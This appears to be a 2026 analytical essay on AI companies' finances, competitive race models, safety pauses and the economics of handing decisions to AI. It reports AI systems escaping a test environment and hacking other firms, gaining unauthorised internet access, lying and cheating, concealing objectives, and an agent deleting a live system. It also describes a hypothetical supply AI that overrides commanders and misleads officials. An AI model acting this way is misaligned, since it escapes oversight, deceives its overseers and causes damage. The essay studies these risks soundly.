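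Anthropic could absorb some disappointing results. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the part of the November 2 total that Anthropic can terminate, or that depends on conditions, at about $213.8 billion, which leaves roughly $680 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That could cover a bad year, but probably not several.

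As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty that most companies lack. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors could therefore defend a decision to sell less for the sake of safety, but the duty doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes its suppliers. If it stopped selling its models for a month, it would lose about $5.7 billion of revenue at the third-quarter rate, while payments under these contracts averaged about $5.9 billion a month.

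Agents are one likely source of the extra demand, because they use far more tokens than a person typing questions. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim of having millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. Commitments on this scale therefore give a developer a reason to encourage agents to do more work, for longer and with less supervision.

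### Copies that work for the developer

Most of Anthropic's computing doesn't serve customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, four times what it spent on serving customers. That figure can't be right for computing alone, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that total went to serving customers. If serving them cost $2.4 billion, as Kahn's figures imply, about $6.5 billion remained for research, between two and three times as much.

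Epoch AI's formula helps explain why research takes so much of a developer's compute budget. If c is 1, output depends on the product of training and inference compute, which is largest when the developer splits a fixed budget equally between the two. A company whose sales are growing severalfold a year has reason to put more than half into research, because it is training models now for a much larger market later.

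Some of that research computing goes to training runs and short experiments rather than to copies doing a worker's job, so $6.5 billion is a poor guide to the size of the internal workforce. OpenAI published a more direct measure in November 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If a thousand researchers used that much on 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million.

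How busy the chips are determines whether this internal deployment pays better than selling the same output. If OpenAI's serving costs were similar to Anthropic's, $2,400 of output would cost about $350 in computing to produce. A developer with spare chips under a fixed contract owes the $350 anyway, so almost any useful result justifies the work. But when customers are waiting for capacity, a researcher's daily use costs the developer up to $2,400 in lost sales, and the research has to be worth more than that.

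The shortage looks real. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. Even during such a shortage, a developer can earn more by using its chips for research than by selling their output, because a sale brings in money once, whereas a research result can improve every later copy. If a developer had $40 billion of annual sales and more customers than chips, software that got just 1.5% more output from the same chips would bring in another $600 million a year, enough to cover the thousand researchers. A 10% improvement would cover the cost of using the agents that found it more than six times over in one year. But the research may find nothing, and a developer short of cash may be unable to wait until next year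 for money to pay its suppliers.

Developers have even more reason to use a model internally before release, because they can't sell its output until they finish testing it. They lose no sales of that model by using it themselves, although the chips could be running an older model for customers. Developers may therefore run copies of their strongest models before anyone else can.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", with AI systems improving the next AI systems, and notes the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to rivals. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in the November 2 amendment that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On November 10 it told investors that it had met that definition, based on its expectations for future models and its overall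 rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

As in Karnofsky's scenario, agents already help increase the number of copies by making models cheaper to run, but they do so under human direction and for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer can also use capacity that customers don't want for internal work, so if sales fell, it might at first move copies from paid work to research without reducing their number. It could do this only as long as it could pay for the chips from its reserves or with investors' money.

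## How competition affects deployment and caution

A developer that earns more by running more copies of its models could still release each model slowly and carefully. Even a monopolist would have too little reason to do so, because it would bear only part of the harm its models could cause. A developer with rivals may also lose its market to them while it waits. These two problems, an externality and a race, can each exist without the other.

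### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion in profit but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected harm is $100 billion. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1.75 trillion, its own expected loss is $1.75 billion, and the release leaves it $8.25 billion better off on average.

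The release might still be good for the world, because customers often get far more value from a product than they pay for it. Here their benefits, minus the price, would have to exceed $90 billion, nine times the company's profit. The company doesn't count those benefits, so it would go ahead with or without them. It would gain from the release as long as the chance of disaster stayed below about 1 in 175, but the world would lose at any chance above 1 in 1,000, even if customers gained $90 billion.

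The same gap affects spending on safety. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to the world but only $875 million to the company, so the company would lose money by spending $1 billion on it. A start-up worth $10 billion has even less reason to be careful, since its expected loss is $10 million.

In principle, insurance could close the gap. An insurer that covered all the harm would charge at least $100 billion, so the company would cancel the release. But according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The calculation also leaves out the executives' own lives, reputations and consciences. Because a global catastrophe would hurt them and their shareholders too, they have more reason to be careful than the share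 price alone gives them, but still far less than the harm to everyone would justify.

External cost alone doesn't explain why a company would go ahead if it thought the danger was much greater. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole. If a single release carried a 10% risk, the company in the example would expect to lose $175 billion, far more than it would earn. But if it expected its rivals to build equally dangerous systems anyway, stopping would remove only part of the danger and give up all of the profit.

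### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how far such a race could erode caution. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

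A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the equilibrium follows from what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety by a small amount ε:

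1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains it εse/μ.
2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. The table shows the probability of disaster under this formula and the corresponding formulas for better-informed teams, with μ = 2.

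| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually raise the risk in these cases, because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway and so has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

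Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. It can take full precautions if its lead is large, but it cuts them if the runner-up is close.

Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, that payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five chose complete safety. Yet no team can gain by becoming more careful alone. None of this depends on harm to outsiders, so the race would be dangerous even if the teams bore all the damage.

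Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A merger would end the race between them, but the merged company would still bear only part of any harm and would hold more power. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### When caution costs less

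*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that there is a single winner and that every precaution slows a team down. It also assumes that the only harm carelessness can do is cause a disaster at the end. Later models relax these assumptions, and in some of them companies have more reason to be careful.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a developer that can skip precautions to move faster and save money, at the risk of a setback that hurts only itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that others find out and stop using its products. Suppose two companies divide a market in proportion to their speed, and skipping precautions doubles a company's speed. If only one company skips them, its share rises from a half to two thirds. Once the chance of exposure passes 1 in 4, its expected share falls below a half, so it would do better in that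 market by taking precautions. A large enough prize for finishing first could still make skipping them worthwhile. The threat of exposure also deters only faults that people can detect, and a developer would lose no customers over a model that hid its misalignment well.

A company's position in the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race and responded to their opponent's last move. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Nobody in the game risked a real disaster, but the result suggests that a leader's caution could make a competitor that is trying to catch up less cautious.

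*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model, which separates the effect of racing from the effect of developers ignoring the harm they risk to others. It considers three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company counts only its own, a third of the group's loss. In the model, if they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much compute each may use for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

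Whether the race or the external cost matters more in this calculation depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the race first closes over 90% of the gap in risk, but removing it after the external cost closes no more than about 40%. Averaged over both orders, the race accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the race so that the companies would choose to go that fast, so the model can't test whether they would. Its common rule also serves only the companies' interests, so it too ignores harm to anyone else.

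In Gan's model, safety work can lower the risk without slowing a developer down. Each developer divides its compute between customers, capabilities research, and safety research, with 45% initially going to customers and 5% to safety. If every developer raised the safety share to 25% by taking compute from customers, capabilities research would continue at the same pace and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers in the model lose nothing by serving fewer customers, but real ones would give up nearly half of what they can sell, which is hard for a company that owes its suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year.

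If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. If all developers published their discoveries at once, none could get ahead and there would be no race. This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, which concerned knowledge of a rival's progress rather than access to its discoveries. That finding may not hold in general, though. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

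### What experts expect from competition

These models depend heavily on their assumptions, so it helps to know how seriously specialists take competition as a danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously, see the group's estimates and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

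The experts each rated the risks they knew well from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One risk, "competitive dynamics", covered AI developers or states that race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

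Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about as many points, but from a higher starting point, to 12%. The experts may have thought that competition is easier to manage, although Saeri and colleagues caution that their design can't show why some estimates fell more than others.

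The 16.6% is not a forecast of loss of control, because a cyberattack or a financial crash could pass its financial threshold, which is a thousandth of the $100 trillion in the example above. The risks also overlap, since a race could cause harm by leading a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward. Such specialists tend to give higher estimates than forecasters with good track records. The survey is better evidence that specialists rank competition among the most serious risks than it is for any particular probability.

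### Warnings alongside expansion

Both leading American developers have made some of their caution depend on what their rivals do. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused.

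About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, published that October, cover risks. According to Nolan, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. It also warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Meanwhile, Anthropic was raising money and signing contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing.

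Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone would be weak evidence that Anthropic believes them. But Amodei has given similar warnings in public for years. Together, they show that a company can take the danger seriously and still expand, as the race models predict when a developer expects others to carry on without it. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's expansion is due to rivals, since it could also be expanding because some of the harm would fall on others or because it is optimistic about its safeguards.

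### Pauses, a cancelled model and a restricted one

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies' systems. On August 7, it announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. On August 18, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

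OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research used a little over half of that, as it did of OpenAI's chips in 2025, two weeks of research computing cost about $1.1 billion. This is a rough upper limit, because the pause stopped only part of the research, and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported. The lost time probably hurt OpenAI more than the expense.

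OpenAI released Astra in early September, only about a month after announcing the slowdown, even though it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. The company had said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). So many people used Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

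The August pause was therefore mostly a delay, but some of the safeguards OpenAI introduced with it had a lasting cost. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. This monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it covered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI did not plan to pass the cost directly to customers.

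A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It was broader and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training resumed without internet access, a restriction that Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes. The pause did little to slow releases of models that OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same month as Astra, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

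OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the better evidence of restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October but held it back on September 28. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but also more prone to unauthorised behaviour. It was nearly ready for sale, and if it would have raised OpenAI's sales by 10%, each month without it cost the company over $300 million.

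OpenAI also had commercial reasons for that decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company that had just turned subscribers away could not have served much extra demand. It also didn't have to wait long. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The case is good evidence that companies will hold back a model whose faults would annoy customers. A company has much less reason to wait when customers would never notice the fault, even if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

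Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clearer attempt to prevent harm to others. The model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. About two months later, in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to general customers, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. General customers thus got most of the abilities after a delay, while access to some of the most dangerous ones remained limited. The amount of lost sales is unknown, but Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

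These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which no company can wait at all. But the delays lasted between eleven days and about two months, whereas Gan's common rule would add more than four years. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also did not follow its example. Days before OpenAI disclosed the August pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, which suggests that caution can also help a company keep its staff.

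Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged more effort on safety would have a downside but said it would be worth it. By then he had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. In its November 30 statement, OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in persuading its rivals to slow down too, but its argument matches what the models predict for a developer that pauses alone.

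## Handing decisions to AI in companies and governments

Once a developer releases a model, customers decide what to let it do. A bank, for example, can have a model summarise loan applications or let it decide which ones to approve. Premise 2 is that companies and governments gain by handing over such decisions. How much they gain depends largely on what it costs to keep a person involved.

### Three degrees of delegation

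A company that "uses AI" to handle insurance claims may be doing any of three things:

- The AI advises. A claims officer asks a model what a policy covers, then does the rest of the work and makes the decision.
- The AI acts subject to approval. It reads the claim and prepares a decision, which takes effect only when the officer agrees.
- The AI acts alone. It decides the claim and sends the payment, and people find out afterwards, if at all.

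The line between an AI that needs human approval and one that acts alone is blurry. An officer may approve claims in batches of a hundred, or have an hour to veto each payment before it goes out. If she has no time to review the claims or payments, she approves them in name only, and the AI is acting alone even though the company never decided to let it.

### The cost of keeping a person involved

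Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the 2025 price of an hour's worth of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5 at $10 per million tokens.

If a colleague earning $75 an hour then takes ten minutes to check the result, the check costs $12.50, more than the AI's work did. The table uses the same wage throughout and assumes that AI advice halves the time a person needs.

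| Who does the task | Cost of AI | Cost of person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | – | $75 | $75 |
| A person with AI advice | $1–10 | $37.50 | $38.50–47.50 |
| AI, with a person's approval | $1–10 | $12.50 | $13.50–22.50 |
| AI alone | $1–10 | – | $1–10 |

Moving from a person alone to AI with human approval saves at least $52.50, and removing the approval saves only another $12.50. A company can therefore get most of the saving while keeping a person in charge. But human approval then makes up 56% to 93% of the remaining cost, so it is the obvious thing to cut next, and a rival that cuts it can do the work for less than half as much.

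As AI gets cheaper, the check makes up a larger share of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. After one more year at that rate, the AI's part of this task would cost between 8 and 77 cents, and the check would account for at least 94% of the total.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of checking, which is the main reason an unreliable model is expensive. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that customers should count the full cost of a successful outcome, including repeated attempts and human review. If half of the AI's attempts fail and a person checks every attempt, a success costs $27 to $45, still less than paying a person to do the task. If three quarters fail, it costs $54 to $90, and the company may save nothing.

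Speed and volume add to the pressure to hand decisions to AI. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that leading models completed a set of office tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, although that figure leaves out the human input that real work needs. At that speed, an AI would finish an hour-long task in 36 seconds, and a ten-minute human check would make the task take nearly 18 times as long. One reviewer could check 48 such tasks in an eight-hour day, while a single copy of the AI could complete 800. Some actions, such as blocking a fraudulent payment or cutting off a hacker, can come too late if they have to wait for human approval.

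Some people already run more agents than they could check carefully. The heaviest Codex users inside OpenAI generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running tasks in parallel, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8 hour tasks as Codex adoption soars*. A person who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have less than eight minutes for each hour of it.

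### When a check is worth its price

A check pays for itself when the average loss it prevents is larger than its cost. That average is the chance of a serious error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the loss the error would cause. If a model makes a serious error once in 200 tasks and reviewers catch half of these errors, the $12.50 check pays for itself only when an error would cost more than $5,000. That may be true of a legal contract or an order for medicines, but it is rarely true of a product description.

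As models improve, serious errors become rarer, so an error has to cost more before the human check is worth paying for. At one serious error in 2,000 tasks, the check pays for itself only if an error would cost more than $50,000. Better models therefore give companies a reason to remove people from decisions where mistakes are rarer but more costly.

The company's calculation also leaves out costs to others. Suppose an error costs the company $1,000 and the public another $9,000. At the original error rate, the check prevents an average loss of $25 per task, twice what the check costs, but only $2.50 of that loss would have fallen on the company.

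Reviewers may also catch fewer errors than a company expects because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract this bias, but it uses up the time the company was trying to save.

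Companies also have cheaper options than checking everything. Checking one task in ten costs $1.25 per task and shows how often the AI goes wrong, though it can't prevent an irreversible mistake in the other nine. Software can test some work automatically, and a second model can review the first model's work, although a copy with the same weights may miss the same faults. Companies can therefore oversee AI cheaply where results are easy to test, but this is harder for hiring decisions or budgets, where a mistake may take years to show.

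### What makes a role dangerous

The harm an unchecked error can do depends on the job. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that affect the risk of loss of control: criticality, meaning the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as power grids or financial systems; access, meaning the AI's affordances; and permissions.

A hospital might use copies of one model for two jobs:

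| | Answering visitors' questions | Restocking medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low, since a wrong answer about visiting hours wastes a trip | High, since a shortage can delay treatment |
| Access | The hospital's public web pages | Stock records and suppliers' ordering systems |
| Permissions | Reply to the visitor | Place orders and spend the hospital's money |

A hospital might use two copies of the same model, one to give visitors directions and the other to restock insulin. A fault in their shared weights that makes the first copy give bad directions could also make the second let the insulin run out. The hospital could make restocking safer by letting the agent only draft orders and having a pharmacist place them. This would reduce the agent's permissions, but the job would remain just as critical.

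A trivial job can also become dangerous if the AI doing it has too much access. If the visitors' chatbot ran on an account that could edit patient records, a fault in it could harm patients, even though it only has to answer simple questions. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. An AI agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Security engineers try to avoid such accidents by giving each program only the access its task requires, a rule known as least privilege.

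Bengio and colleagues warn that organisations may come under pressure to cut back on safeguards of this kind when they are slow or expensive to develop. If orders above $500 are waiting too long for a pharmacist's signature, the hospital might make the seemingly minor change of raising the limit to $5,000, and the agent would then make far larger purchases alone. Government departments also have tight budgets and backlogs, though they have no rivals to undercut. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the fear of falling behind leads institutions to adopt AI before the safeguards are ready. It compares this to the steam age, when industrialists argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while deadly boiler explosions stayed frequent into the early 1900s.

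### How an institution comes to depend on AI

Having people approve an AI's decisions protects an institution from bad ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the institution could manage without the AI. A government office that decides 10,000 benefit claims a month needs 63 people if each claim takes an hour and each employee works 160 hours a month. If an AI prepares the decisions and an employee spends ten minutes checking each one, the office needs only 11.

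Suppose the office finds a serious fault and switches the AI off. Its 11 remaining employees can decide 1,760 claims a month, so the backlog grows by more than 8,000 a month. If the office needs six months to hire and train replacements, about 49,000 people will be waiting by then. Managers who know this have a strong reason to leave a faulty system running while somebody tries to repair it, even though a person has approved every decision.

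The employees who stay may also lose some of their skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who used AI to help find tumours. Three months after the AI was introduced, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. A separate study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This is weaker evidence, because people who think less critically may use AI more. The clinical result is more worrying for a hospital that relies on its doctors to take over when the AI fails, but it comes from one setting, and nobody yet knows how widely such losses occur or how quickly practice would reverse them.

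Other people and systems also adjust to the AI. A supplier might plan its deliveries around the restocking agent's orders, and the hospital's accounting software might use the agent's figures as its only record of stock. Switching the agent off would then disrupt the supplier's deliveries and the hospital's accounting, even though the agent did neither job.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A hospital may keep the right to overrule its agent, but it can't tell when to do so if only the agent counts the stock. Control in this sense comes in degrees. A hospital that can't restock without its agent can still choose which treatments to offer until the medicines run out. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below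 superhuman ability can cause people to lose some control, even if the AI gains none. If this happened across many institutions, the result could be what researchers call gradual disempowerment.

### A hypothetical supply system

Bollinger and colleagues combine these mechanisms in a hypothetical scenario called "institutional compromise". Under economic and political pressure, a defence ministry quickly installs an AI system to manage its supplies, with little testing. The AI can use the ministry's stock, purchasing, transport and budget systems. It pursues its efficiency targets aggressively, reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and starts making purchases that depart from commanders' intentions. When officials question its decisions, it gives explanations that satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding alone.

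Over six months, the ministry's supply chain comes to depend on these decisions, and officials can hardly overrule the system without disrupting operations. They discover the problem only during a war, when forward positions run short of supplies and the ministry can't undo the arrangements quickly enough.

In the scenario, the ministry gave the system all of its access, so nobody breaks into anything. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the scenario requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They also describe how oversight can fade when an agent proves useful, as its operators review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and hand over authority they never meant to give.

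The scenario illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that it is common. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their framework against a confirmed incident, because there has been none. The AWS outage, which they call a small-scale version, ended within a day and left no lasting dependence. The scenario also requires several failures to coincide: hasty testing, officials who accept weak explanations, and six months in which nobody compares supplies with needs. An ordinary audit might stop this sequence. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs such as purchases concentrated among fewer suppliers and contract changes that gradually widen what the system is allowed to do.

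### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by December 2026, 25.0% of American business establishments did, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. An average of six rounds of the survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that larger firms use AI more.

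More than half of the businesses in the payments company Ramp's records paid for an AI product in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure and compares it with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, which helps explain McKinsey's high figure.

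| What it measures | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US establishments that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Late 2026 |
| US firms with 250 or more employees that did so | 40.7% | Average to early October 2026 |
| US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| McKinsey's respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

These figures provide little information about governments, and they count a firm as a user even if its staff only ask a chatbot for advice. Surveys of employees suggest that use is often light. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Another study that Gallup worked on puts weekly use at 28%, according to *Polls show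 how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

A small group of workers relies on AI much more heavily than the average worker. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of those who worked, 55% did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The savings were also larger among senior employees, who presumably make more of the important decisions.

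Many companies have yet to see much financial benefit from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Premise 2 is a claim about profit, so these results count against it for most present uses. They are weaker evidence against it for consequential roles, because firms that use AI mainly for advice have not tried the kinds of delegation that save the most in the debugging example.

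Good data on AI that acts without approval are scarce, and the available figures are mixed. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, two thirds of firms that used AI in late 2025 and early 2026 mainly used it to help people with their tasks. But OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. This figure measures how much work people delegate at a time, not whether they check the result. In OpenAI's own research organisation, people still intervened at least once during most of the longer tasks that agents completed.

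### Is adoption slow and reversible?

One serious objection to the argument about dependence is that institutions are adopting AI slowly and could still go back. The Census measure of adoption has risen only from about 18% to 25% in a year, and most firms have kept the people who could take the work back. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. A typical company that switched off its AI tools today would probably lose little more than some time.

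The reply is weaker for the most important institutions, because a few banks, hospitals or ministries could come to depend on AI while the national average stayed low. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that disappear when a company stops hiring, and the loss of skill among people who keep their jobs, as happened to the clinicians in the tumour study. Adoption has also been 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

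Organisations could also become dependent on AI suddenly. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, finds that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until economic downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). Goldman expects the current pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year, while sceptics think managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, a recession could lead many organisations to dismiss their human backup within a few months, when they could least afford to rehire those workers.

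## AI in cars and robots

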